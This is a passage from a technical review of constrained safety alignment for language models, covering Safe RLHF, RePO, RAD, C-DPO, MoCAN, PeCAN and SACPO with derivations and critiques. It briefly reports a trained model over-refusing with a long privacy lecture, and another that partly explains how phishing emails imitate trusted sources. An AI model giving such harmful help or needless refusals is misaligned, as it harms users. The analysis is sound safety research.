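At any finite λ, however, harmful answers remain possible. Chittepu and colleagues, in their work on inference-time alignment, include the cost in the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. With the rectified cost, it becomes

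$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\max(0,c(x,y))}{\beta}\right).$$

An exponential is never zero. Take the earlier model that can refuse, with reward 0, or answer, with reward 1 and cost 1. If the reference model answers half the time and β is 0.1, the best policy answers 50% of the time at λ = 1, 0.67% at λ = 1.5 and 0.0045% at λ = 2. The probability reaches zero only as λ goes to infinity. In that limit, the policy keeps just the answers with c ≤ 0 and weights them by π_ref · exp(r/β). (Kim, Kim and colleagues also return to the original safety objective and derive a closed-form best policy, for a method called SafeDPO.)

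Real language models can't reach the limit either. Their output layer gives every token some probability, so ordinary sampling could in principle produce any answer, including a harmful one. The theorem therefore describes a target that training can only approach. Ruling out an answer completely requires intervening during generation.

#### A weight that only rises

The strict limit also changes the role of λ. Strong duality normally requires a policy strictly below the limit, but the average of max(0, c) can't go below zero. Peng and colleagues therefore treat λ as a growing penalty, not a Lagrange multiplier, and update it by

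$$\lambda' = \min\big(\lambda + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0,c)],\; \lambda_{\max}\big).$$

This λ never falls. For Alpaca-7B, it was kept between 1 and 15, with α = 0.1. If the average violation stayed at 2, λ would rise from 1 to 15 in 70 updates. After that, the method trains with a fixed weight on harmful answers. At λ = 15, an answer with a cost of 0.1 is penalized by only 1.5 points, so mild violations can persist if they earn enough reward.

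PPO complicates the penalty further because it uses advantages rather than raw costs. A harmful answer that is less harmful than expected has a favourable cost advantage, so applying max(0, ·) to advantages would not pick out the harmful answers. RePO instead splits each batch by the sign of the cost. It trains the policy on reward alone for answers with c ≤ 0, and on the same λ-weighted mixture of reward and cost as Safe RLHF for the rest.

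The split departs from the theorem in how it treats refusals. A refusal goes into the safe group, so if its reward is lower than expected, the update makes refusing less likely, even where the model would usually give a harmful response otherwise. Under the exact gradient, the refusal would also get credit for avoiding the penalty.

#### Results on two models

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, a stepwise method from Wachi and colleagues. The first three columns of results are based on the version 1.0 Beaver scorers, which also guided RePO's training. The last column is based on GPT-4o's judgments on a different set of prompts.

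| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Cost at or below 0 | Safe, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
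| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

RePO was the safest method on both models, and it also earned more reward than Safe RLHF. Something other than the constraint must have differed to produce the higher reward. Every policy that satisfies the per-answer limit also satisfies the average limit, so perfect training under the average limit would reach at least as high a value of F.

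Several settings besides the penalty differed between RePO and its baselines. The Alpaca baseline was the published Beaver-v1, which Dai and colleagues trained with a KL weight of 0.1, while RePO used 0.05. RePO also multiplied the reward signal by 0.1 and left the cost signal at full strength. On Llama, where Peng and colleagues trained the baseline, RePO used 2.5 times the baseline's learning rate. They call the comparison an ablation, a test that changes only one component, but with these differences it can't show how much the rectified penalty contributed. The falling number of unsafe answers during training is better evidence for their diagnosis, since the average cost alone would not have shown that decline.

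#### What the per-answer limit covers

The strict limit covers the prompts used in training, and RePO's results were weaker on other kinds of prompt. GPT-4o judged 94% of the answers from Alpaca trained with RePO safe on prompts from the Safe RLHF test set, but 84.7% on a set of malicious instructions and 49% on a set about physical safety. One prompt in that last set asks for a reason to hold soda in your mouth for an hour to remove plaque. Safe RLHF scored lower on all three sets, at 81%, 66.3% and 22%.

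The limit also applies to the learned cost, not to true harm. Suppose a reference model gives harmful answers half the time, and the cost model misclassifies 15% of harmful answers and 15% of safe ones. A policy that dropped every flagged answer would have no violations as measured by the cost model. But 7.5% of the original answers would be harmful and unflagged, and 42.5% would be safe and unflagged, so 15% of the remaining answers would be harmful. Training for reward could raise that share, because harmful answers that look safe can be very helpful.

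### Leaving a margin for sampling error

A developer can only estimate a policy's average cost from a sample, so a model that appears to meet the limit may exceed it. This problem is separate from compensation, and Chittepu and colleagues address it in their work on high-confidence safety constraints. The developer chooses δ, the highest acceptable chance of releasing a model whose true average cost is above τ. The method then has three stages.

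1. It divides the prompts into a training set and a held-out safety set.
2. It trains a candidate model, requiring the sampled average cost to stay below the limit by a margin that grows with the spread of the costs.
3. It scores the candidate's answers to the held-out prompts and releases the model only if an upper confidence bound on the average cost meets the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the base model.

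Let ĉ be the sampled average cost and s the sample standard deviation. For n sampled answers, the standard upper confidence bound on the true average is ĉ + m(n)s, where m(n) is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by √n. The training constraint uses a wider margin:

$$\hat c + K s \le \tau, \qquad K = 4\,m(B) + 2\,m(n_s).$$

Here B is the batch size and n_s is the size of the safety set. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 because they balanced safety and helpfulness well in experiments. The extra margin compensates for evaluating many versions of the policy during training, since some will look safe by luck. The final test looks at one finished model on fresh data, so it needs a smaller margin:

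$$\hat c + m(n_s)\,s \le \tau.$$

The training and test bounds differ greatly in practice. With their settings of δ = 0.1, 4,000 safety prompts and 128 sampled answers per step (if B counts all four processors), K is about 0.5. In the population where 90% of answers cost −5 and 10% cost 5, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 3. The training bound is then −4 + 0.5 × 3 = −2.5, which fails a limit of −3, while the test bound of about −3.94 passes.

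The training margin penalises spread, which discourages offsetting harmful answers with very safe ones, but the final test can still approve a model that gives harmful answers 10% of the time. The penalty also applies to spread from answers that are safer than average. With K = 0.5, making an answer slightly more harmful would improve the bound if that answer were more than two standard deviations safer than average.

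#### When does the guarantee hold?

With δ = 0.1, the method releases a model whose average cost is above τ at most 10% of the time, if its assumptions hold. The held-out answers must be independent samples, and their average cost must follow a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation with 4,000 answers. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it needs a known range for the costs. Future prompts must also resemble the held-out ones. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users who rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection could weaken the guarantee.

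A developer also weakens the test by trying another candidate each time one fails. If ten unsafe candidates each have an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 65%.

The printed algorithm and proof also mistakenly compare the upper bound on cost with zero instead of τ. This makes no difference at τ = 0, but at τ = −12, a model with an average cost of −1 would pass the printed test. The formula above fixes this by comparing the bound with τ.

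Even with the fix, the guarantee applies only to the average of a learned cost, not to any single answer or prompt. Because the cost model is trained only on rankings, its zero point is arbitrary.

#### Results of the safety test

In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, the method never returned a model that exceeded the limit of zero. Each trial resampled 1,000 training prompts. With no failures in 30 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, just low enough to support the promised maximum of 10%. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials don't show how reliably the test rejects unsafe models.

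A second experiment used Llama 3.2-3B, with 72,000 training samples and 4,000 held-out prompts. Chittepu and colleagues tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, once each. The high-confidence method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. The training margin may fully explain the difference. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, K = 0.5 means that training targets an average cost about five points below the stated limit, and Safe RLHF might have met every limit too with the same margin. The method's guarantee comes from the held-out test, which would be equally useful after ordinary Safe RLHF training.

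### Comparing the whole distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a limit should cover the whole distribution of costs, including rare and severe harm. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also criticises Safe RLHF and SACPO as risk-neutral. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) lets users request improvements at chosen points of the distribution.

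RAD builds on first-order stochastic dominance. One distribution dominates another if, at every level, it is at least as likely to exceed that level. High costs are bad, so the aim is for the reference model's costs to dominate the trained model's. Equivalently, if the quantile Q(q) is the cost that a share q of answers doesn't exceed, the trained model's Q_π(q) must be no higher than the reference model's Q_ref(q) for every q.

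Suppose each model's answers fall into four equal groups, from safest to most harmful.

| | Safest quarter | Second | Third | Most harmful quarter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Trained model | −6 | −4 | −1 | 5 | −1.5 |
| Improvement | 4 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 2.5 |

The average falls by 2.5 points, but there is no dominance, because the worst quarter has become more harmful.

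#### The loss and what it misses

RAD measures improvement by adding up only the positive gaps and requires the total to reach a chosen κ:

$$G(\pi) = \int_0^1 \max\big(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

To make this trainable, Chittepu and colleagues rewrite G as an optimal transport problem, which looks for the way to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. Here, moving a unit of probability from a trained-model cost a to a reference cost b carries a penalty of max(0, b − a). Pairing the two lists in sorted order achieves this minimum. In the table, the pairs have penalties of 4, 4, 3 and 0, so G = 11/4 = 2.75. The researchers then add a small entropy term, which spreads probability across more pairs and makes the loss smooth, and solve the resulting problem with Sinkhorn iterations. These repeatedly rescale the rows and columns of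 a matrix until its row and column totals match the two distributions.

The trained model in the table therefore satisfies κ = 2.5, even though its worst answers have become worse. G counts only improvements, so the constraint doesn't enforce dominance. G is also never smaller than the fall in average cost, so any policy that lowers the average by κ meets the RAD constraint. This version is therefore no stricter than a limit on the average. The exact loss also has no gradient to correct the trained model where it is already worse than the reference. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee requires the negative gaps to vanish, and they report that these gaps typically approach zero near convergence. Limiting the negative gaps directly would be a more reliable way to get dominance.

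#### Giving more weight to the worst answers

The more useful part of RAD is a weight w(q) inside the integral, which can emphasise the most harmful answers. The weights correspond to spectral risk measures, a tool from finance that averages the quantiles of a distribution with more weight on bad outcomes:

$$\rho_w = \int_0^1 w(q)\,Q(q)\,dq.$$

Uniform weights give the ordinary average. Putting all the weight evenly on the worst 10% of answers gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is their average cost. In the population with 10% harmful answers, the average is −4 but this CVaR is 5. Value at risk (VaR) is instead a single quantile of the costs. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) favours CVaR because it finds that a single quantile often understates the risk beyond it.

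The weighting also fixes the problem in the table's example. With all the weight on the most harmful quarter, G is zero, so the trained model fails the constraint.

Chittepu and colleagues tested seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, with κ = 10. They gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10, which is equivalent because the reference model's average cost was about zero. The table gives averages over three runs. The last two columns come from HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts outside the training data. GPT-4o-mini chose the less harmful answer, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

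| Method | Safe, by cost model | Wins against Safe RLHF | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, uniform | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| RAD, Wang distortion | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| RAD, power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

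The uniform version did no better than Safe RLHF, as expected from the mathematics. The CVaR version had the highest share of safe answers and made the intended trade-off, lowering the cost of the worst answers while slightly raising the overall average. On HarmBench, the power and exponential weightings had the clearest lead, but the evidence is modest because there were only three runs, with standard deviations of several points. RAD also used a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than the Safe RLHF baseline, so the weighting may not account for all of the difference.

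RAD pools the costs of all prompts, so even true dominance wouldn't protect each prompt. Suppose the reference model's answers to two prompts have costs of −5 and 5, and the trained model's answers have costs of 4 and −6. When sorted, the trained model's costs (−6 and 4) are each lower than the reference model's (−5 and 5), so the reference costs dominate. But the answer to the first prompt has gone from safe to harmful. The guarantee is also relative to the reference model, and it relies on a learned cost that was again trained without safety labels.

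### How much helpfulness do stricter limits give up?

With the same scorers and KL penalty, replacing the average limit with a per-answer limit cannot raise the best achievable F. Its effect depends heavily on the cost model's false alarms. When the cost model wrongly flags a harmless answer, an average limit still lets the policy give that answer if it is useful enough and safer answers offset its cost, whereas a strict per-answer limit forbids it. Offsetting hides real harm, but it also limits the effect of some of the cost model's mistakes, so removing it could increase over-refusal.

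The published results don't measure the effect on helpfulness well. RePO raised Alpaca-7B's learned reward by about one point, but Peng and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a single overall preference that put harmlessness first, so the win rates don't isolate helpfulness. In one sample, when a user asks for a baseball player's home address, the Safe RLHF model declines in one sentence, while the RePO model lectures at length on privacy and ends with a disclaimer about machine-generated text.

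Chittepu and colleagues evaluated the high-confidence method's helpfulness and harmlessness separately, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge on 100 test prompts. For helpfulness, GPT-4o-mini preferred the method's Llama answers 55% of the time and Safe RLHF's answers 30% of the time. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%. A stricter limit shouldn't make a model more helpful, so the change of training algorithm probably contributed to these results too.

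RAD offers the clearest sign of a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. The CVaR, VaR and linear versions won fewer comparisons on learned reward than Safe RLHF, while the other four roughly matched it. The CVaR version therefore gave up some helpfulness, though it had the largest share of safe answers. The power and exponential versions kept most of the safety gain without a clear loss of reward. But these comparisons use prompts from a safety dataset, where a good refusal can count as helpful. Testing the models on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous would better measure how much helpfulness they lose.

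## How can the constrained problem be solved without online reinforcement learning?

In online reinforcement learning, the policy generates new answers at every step, and Safe RLHF adjusts λ while the policy is still changing. In principle, neither is necessary, because with a KL penalty the best policy for any λ has an explicit formula. A developer can use this formula to estimate the right λ before training, from the reference model's answers alone, and then train the policy with a supervised loss on pairs of answers.

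### The best policy for a given λ

For a fixed λ, training maximises the average of r_λ = r − λc minus the KL penalty. For a prompt x, define the policy

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r_\lambda(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z_\lambda(x)},$$

where Z_λ(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the reference model tilted towards answers with high r_λ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

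$$r_\lambda(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\lambda(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z_\lambda(x).$$

Now take any policy π and substitute this expression for r_λ into the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_\lambda] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z_\lambda(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is zero if π equals π_λ and negative otherwise, so π_λ is the only optimal policy. Liu and colleagues give this proof in their work on C-DPO, the constrained form of direct preference optimization.

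The formula can't be used directly to generate answers, because Z_λ(x) is a sum over every possible answer, but the formula is enough to find λ.

### Finding λ with a one-dimensional search

The last equation also gives the highest value of the objective for each λ, which is β log Z_λ(x) for a single prompt. Averaging over prompts and adding back the term λτ from the Lagrangian gives the dual function:

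$$D(\lambda) = \lambda\tau + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big].$$

The right λ is the one that minimises D, subject to λ ≥ 0. Huang and colleagues base their method on this closed form, which contains the reference model and the two scorers but no trained policy. Its first two derivatives are

$$D'(\lambda) = \tau - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c], \qquad D''(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(c\,|\,x)\big].$$

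A variance is never negative, so D is convex, any local minimum is global, and the expected cost of π_λ never rises as λ grows. If the expected cost at λ = 0 is within the limit, λ stays at zero. Otherwise, the developer searches for the λ at which the expected cost equals τ, for example by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. This λ is unique as long as some prompts have answers with different costs.

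Suppose the reference model gives two answers with equal probability. The harmful answer has reward 2 and cost 2, and the harmless one has reward 0 and cost −2. With β = 1, their combined scores are 2 − 2λ and 2λ, so π_λ gives the harmful answer with probability σ(2 − 4λ).

| λ | Chance of the harmful answer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 1.52 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 27% | −0.92 |
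| 0.775 | 25% | −1.00 |
| 1 | 12% | −1.52 |

With no constraint, the expected cost is about 1.52. A limit of τ = 0 requires λ = 0.5, and a limit of τ = −1 requires λ ≈ 0.775. For the second limit, a bisection search between 0 and 1 would test 0.5 and then 0.75, where the cost is still too high. It would next test 0.875, where the cost is −1.27, lower than necessary, and then continue between 0.75 and 0.875.

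Real models have too many possible answers to list, so the developer samples n answers per prompt from the reference model and scores each one once. For any λ, answer i gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big((r_i - \lambda c_i)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\big((r_j - \lambda c_j)/\beta\big)},$$

and the estimated expected cost for that prompt is the weighted average of the c_i. Trying another λ, another limit or another β needs only new arithmetic on the stored scores.

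Huang and colleagues search by gradient descent, which also works with several limits at once, instead of halving an interval. Their convergence theorem bounds the curvature of D by G/β, where G is the largest absolute value of a cost, but the bound should be G²/β because the curvature is a variance divided by β. In the example, G/β is 2, while the curvature at λ = 0.5 is 4. The step size in the theorem can therefore be too large. Halving an interval avoids this problem when there is only one limit.

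### How DPO follows from the same formula

Once λ is known, the remaining task is ordinary RLHF with r_λ as the reward. PPO could do it, but direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, can do it without reinforcement learning.

DPO starts from the rearranged formula, in which the score of an answer is β log(π_λ/π_ref) plus β log Z_λ(x). The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Both scores contain the same β log Z_λ(x), so the intractable sum cancels. What remains is a prediction of preferences in terms of the policy's own probabilities, and training minimises the usual loss on that prediction:

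$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big).$$

DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, with both probabilities measured against the reference model's. In its original form, it learns from annotators' choices and needs no reward model. Here, the preferences have to reflect r − λc, where r is the helpfulness reward, c is the harmlessness cost and λ is the weight on the cost. No annotator judged this combination, so both C-DPO and the scorer-based form of one-shot dualization use trained reward and cost models to relabel the pairs.

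The two problems have the same solution only if the labels are drawn at random, with y_1 winning with probability σ(r_λ(x, y_1) − r_λ(x, y_2)). In the example with λ = 0.775, the harmful answer should win 25% of the time. DPO's loss is then lowest when the policy gives the harmful answer 25% of the time, as π_λ does. The equivalence also assumes enough pairs and a model flexible enough to fit them.

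### Constrained DPO

C-DPO alternates between DPO and updates to λ. Liu and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from *BeaverTails* and scored every answer once with the version 1.0 reward and cost models. Each of 15 rounds then had four steps:

1. Label the answer with the higher r − λc in each pair as preferred.
2. Run DPO on the relabelled pairs, with β = 0.1.
3. Sample four answers from the trained model to each of 1,000 training prompts, and average their costs.
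4. Raise λ by 0.04 for every point by which that average exceeds τ, or lower it by 0.04 for every point below.

The final model has the highest average reward among those that met the limit. λ started at 0.5 and settled near 0.4 after several rounds. The best model came from rounds eight and nine.

Step 4 moves λ against the derivative D′(λ) in order to minimise D. Unlike Safe RLHF, the method trains the policy at one λ before changing it, so the measured cost is much closer to that of the optimal policy for that λ. But Huang and colleagues point out that the printed update doesn't prevent λ from falling below zero. If the cost limit is loose, λ could become negative, and r − λc would then reward harm.

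Step 1 also departs from the theory. Liu and colleagues say that the labels should be drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model, but to save computation they always prefer the answer with the higher score, which discards the size of the difference. In the two-answer example, the harmful answer wins every comparison when λ is below 0.5 and loses every one when λ is above it. DPO's loss then keeps falling as the policy moves all the way to one answer, so no λ gives the 25% that a limit of −1 requires. The KL penalty was supposed to prevent this all-or-nothing switch. The effect is milder in a real dataset, because different pairs switch at different values of λ and training stops long before probabilities reach zero. Still, the trained policy isn't an estimate of π_λ, and the λ that C-DPO finds is specific to this labelling rule.

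#### What the experiment showed

Before running C-DPO, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama 2 model on the whole *BeaverTails* dataset. Its answers then had an average reward of 1.78 and an average cost of 10.63. DPO for helpfulness alone raised the reward to 6.16 but also raised the cost to 12.45. The C-DPO model at λ = 0.4 met the cost limit of zero and had a reward of 4.26, so it kept more than half of the gain in reward.

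The C-DPO paper also claims much higher rewards than Safe RLHF under the same limit. In the fairest comparison, C-DPO at λ = 1 scored about 2.5 points higher than Beaver-v1 on reward and about two points higher on cost. But C-DPO's starting model already scored 1.39 points higher than Beaver-v1 on reward. Beaver-v1 came from an older base model that had not first been fine-tuned on *BeaverTails*. The difference in reward could therefore come from the starting model, the training method or both. The same two scorers also produced both the training labels and the final grades.

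C-DPO ran on a single graphics processor with 40 GB of memory, partly because it used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues don't give a running time, and each change of λ requires another round of DPO. The method avoids reinforcement learning but isn't fully offline. It samples 4,000 new answers per round, or 60,000 in all, to measure how harmful the model has become.

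### One-shot dualization

Huang and colleagues estimate λ from the closed-form dual, fix it, and then train the model once, which removes the loop of repeated updates to λ and the model. They set the cost limit a margin below the reference model's average cost.

#### With reward and cost models

The model-based version, MoCAN, samples answers from the reference model, scores them, and finds λ by minimising D. It then takes pairs of answers, draws a random preference for each pair using r − λc, and runs DPO. Drawing preferences at random preserves the link to π_λ, which C-DPO loses. The KL weight stays at the chosen β, whereas in Safe RLHF it changes with λ.

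Huang and colleagues used MoCAN for the eight margins compared earlier, where the trained models came close to the predicted changes in average cost. The preference dataset had about 27,000 training and 3,000 test entries. They also varied the amount of data used to estimate λ. About 600 prompts were enough for the estimate to settle, provided each had 128 answers. With fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, the estimate tended to be too high, especially for strict margins. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore prioritize the number of answers per prompt over the number of prompts.

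GPT-4-turbo then compared the trained models with Alpaca-7B, using separate prompts for helpfulness and safety. The comparison also included Beaver-v1 and models trained with DPO for helpfulness alone or safety alone. The MoCAN models had the highest safety win rate at any given helpfulness win rate. The judge's safety instructions are a weak point because they begin with a request to evaluate "the helpfulness and quality" of the answers, before listing the kinds of harm.

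The published samples show how harmful a response can still be at a high λ. The model trained at λ = 2 was asked how to write a phishing email that appears to come from a trusted source. Its response begins with a statement that this can't be done legally, but then describes how such emails copy a real company's formatting, create urgency and link to a convincing fake website.

#### With preference data only

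The preference-based version, PeCAN, replaces the scorers with two language models. DPO trains one of them, π_r, on the helpfulness labels and the other, π_s, on the harmlessness labels. By the rearranged formula, β log(π_r/π_ref) then serves as the reward and −β log(π_s/π_ref) as the cost, apart from an unknown constant for each prompt. Substituting these into the formula for the best policy gives

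$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_r(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_s(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

The best constrained policy is therefore the helpful model, reweighted towards answers that safety training made more likely. At λ = 1, an answer that safety training made half as likely loses half its weight, and at λ = 2 it loses three quarters. (A developer can also apply such a formula while a model writes, instead of training a new one.)

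The limit has to be a margin rather than an absolute threshold because the constants are unknown. PeCAN finds λ from the log-probabilities of sampled reference answers, samples new preference labels for the existing pairs, and trains a third model on them with DPO.

PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN in the GPT-4-turbo comparisons. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the two preliminary models, whose log-probabilities predicted human preferences less reliably than the Beaver scorers did. They didn't test whether PeCAN reaches its margins, so the evidence that λ can be predicted in advance comes only from MoCAN.

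Fluency also suffers in the published PeCAN samples, which come from a model with a low KL weight of 0.025. When a user mentions punching a colleague, the model's answer begins, "I don against advise to try and resolve this disagreement without physical violence." The rest of the answer recommends talking, so this looks like broken grammar rather than harmful advice. The samples from the safety-only model, which had a KL weight of 0.01, contain similar errors.

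PeCAN needs three training runs and still uses models in place of scorers. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) is one of the methods that train no separate scorers. It takes its reward information from an ordinary DPO model.

#### How much computation does it save?

Huang and colleagues trained each model in about 15 hours on one 48 GB GPU. Their claimed saving of at least 25% comes from comparing this with the 20 hours an earlier constrained RLHF method took on a faster GPU. They extrapolated from that method to estimate 40 to 60 hours for Safe RLHF, but Dai and colleagues reported 10 to 20 hours per round, on much more expensive equipment. The saving over Safe RLHF is therefore mainly in hardware, and it combines the effects of fixing λ, replacing PPO with DPO, and using LoRA.

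Fixing λ saves the most computation when a developer wants to compare several limits. The developer can reuse the 128,000 sampled answers for every limit, and then needs only one training run per limit.

### Can answers from the reference model predict the trained model?

One-shot dualization estimates the trained model's cost by reweighting answers that the reference model gave. This works poorly if the trained model often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives. With β = 0.1, the risk is considerable, because each extra point of r_λ multiplies an answer's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

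Suppose that, for a group of prompts, the reference model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times and a harmless one otherwise. The harmful answer is useful enough that its r_λ is one point higher than the harmless answer's, even after the cost penalty. By the formula, π_λ gives the harmful answer about 96% of the time. But a sample of 128 reference answers contains no harmful answer for 88% of these prompts, so the estimated rate of harmful answers is only about 12%, and the estimated λ is too low.

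Missing safe answers causes the opposite error, because the cost then seems harder to reduce than it is and λ comes out too high. If the reference model gives a good safe answer to a prompt 1% of the time, 128 samples miss it on 28% of such prompts, and 16 samples miss it on 85%. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that small samples give overly cautious values of λ. The estimated cost also can never be lower than the average cost of the safest sampled answer to each prompt.

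The number of samples also limits how far reweighting can move from the reference model. Any weighting of n samples has a KL divergence of at most log n from equal weights. For 128 samples that is 4.85, and doubling the number of samples adds only 0.69. The samples cannot represent a policy that moves much further than this from the reference model.

The predictions of Huang and colleagues may have worked so well because their margins were moderate, with the strictest at 5.4 points. It may also be that the trained models never reached π_λ. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, and if a rare harmful answer is missing from those pairs too, training may never make it common. The estimate and the trained model would then miss the same answers, so the prediction would look accurate even though it was wrong for the ideal policy. Such a prediction would still be useful to a developer, but its accuracy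 would depend on the training data and might not hold for a method that explores more widely.

#### When the scorers are wrong

Even a perfect λ inherits the errors of the cost model. Huang and colleagues prove that inaccurate scorers cause only a limited shortfall from the margin. The main version of their theorem describes this as proportional to the scorer's error ε, which is its typical error, on reference answers, in the difference between two costs. The detailed version shows what multiplies it:

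$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \left(\sqrt{\tfrac12} + \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\hat\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big)^{2}\Big]}\,\right)\varepsilon,$$

where π̂ is the policy found with the imperfect scorers. If that policy is the same as the reference model, the factor is 1.4. If it gives only answers that used to make up 1% of the reference model's output, each of them 100 times as often, the factor is about 7.8. An error of one point could then use up more than the strictest margin in the experiments. This is a worst case, but it means that accuracy on reference answers protects less and less as the policy moves away from them.

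#### Updating λ with the trained model

C-DPO measures cost on the trained model's own answers, so it avoids errors from reweighting. If DPO stops short of the best policy, the measured cost reflects that, and λ still moves in the direction that corrects the violation. However, C-DPO requires repeated training. It also uses the same preference pairs throughout, so its measurements can show that a new kind of answer has raised the cost, but those answers never become training examples.

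Later work returns to this kind of loop. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) repeats the dual step with trained policies and compares the result with one-shot training at safety margins from 3 to 9. Estimates from reference answers should be least reliable in the upper part of that range, which is stricter than anything Huang and colleagues tried. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* instead addresses the limits of fixed data, with an online extension whose guarantees don't depend on how well the original pairs cover the possible answers. Its main theory doesn't cover policies limited to what a particular network can represent, and with that limit the constrained problem may no longer be convex.

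A developer could also combine the two approaches by training once at the estimated λ and then correcting it. In the predictions of Huang and colleagues, the average cost fell by about 6.8 points per unit of λ between 0.35 and 0.75. If a trained model in that range had an average cost half a point above its limit, λ would need to rise by about 0.07. The new model's answers also make a better sample for the next estimate. If it has reached the best policy for its own multiplier λ₀, then

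$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\lambda_0}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\lambda-\lambda_0)\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The reward drops out of the weights, and a small change in λ needs only mild reweighting. If λ rises by 0.07 and β = 0.1, each extra point of cost halves an answer's weight. In the original estimate, one point of r_λ changed the weight by a factor of 22,000.

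## Can safety labels on preference pairs replace the reward and cost models?

C-DPO and one-shot dualization avoid reinforcement learning, but they still need trained reward and cost models to compute which answer in a pair scores higher on r − λc. Several other methods train the policy directly on annotators' rankings of the answers and their label of each answer as safe or unsafe. These methods can match Safe RLHF on safety with much simpler training, but most lose the adjustable limit, and all depend heavily on which answers are in the dataset.

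### Helpfulness first, then safety

SACPO, the stepwise method from Wachi and colleagues, replaces both scorers with two runs of preference training. The policy learns from the helpfulness pairs, and the resulting model π_r then learns from the harmlessness pairs. This works in theory because the formula for the best policy splits into factors:

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{-\lambda c(x,y)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_r(y|x)\,e^{-\lambda c(x,y)/\beta}.$$

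As in PeCAN, the constrained optimum is the helpful policy π_r reweighted towards safer answers. It also solves an ordinary KL-regularised problem with π_r as the reference model, −c as the score and β/λ as the KL weight. DPO can solve that problem with harmlessness pairs alone.

In the earlier pair of answers, the harmful one has a reward of 2 and a cost of 2, and the other has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, helpfulness training gives the harmful answer odds of e² to 1, or a probability of 88%. Safety training with λ = 0.775 then multiplies those odds by e^(−3.1), which lowers the probability to 25%. The result is also 25% if safety training comes first, or if a single round of training uses r − λc.

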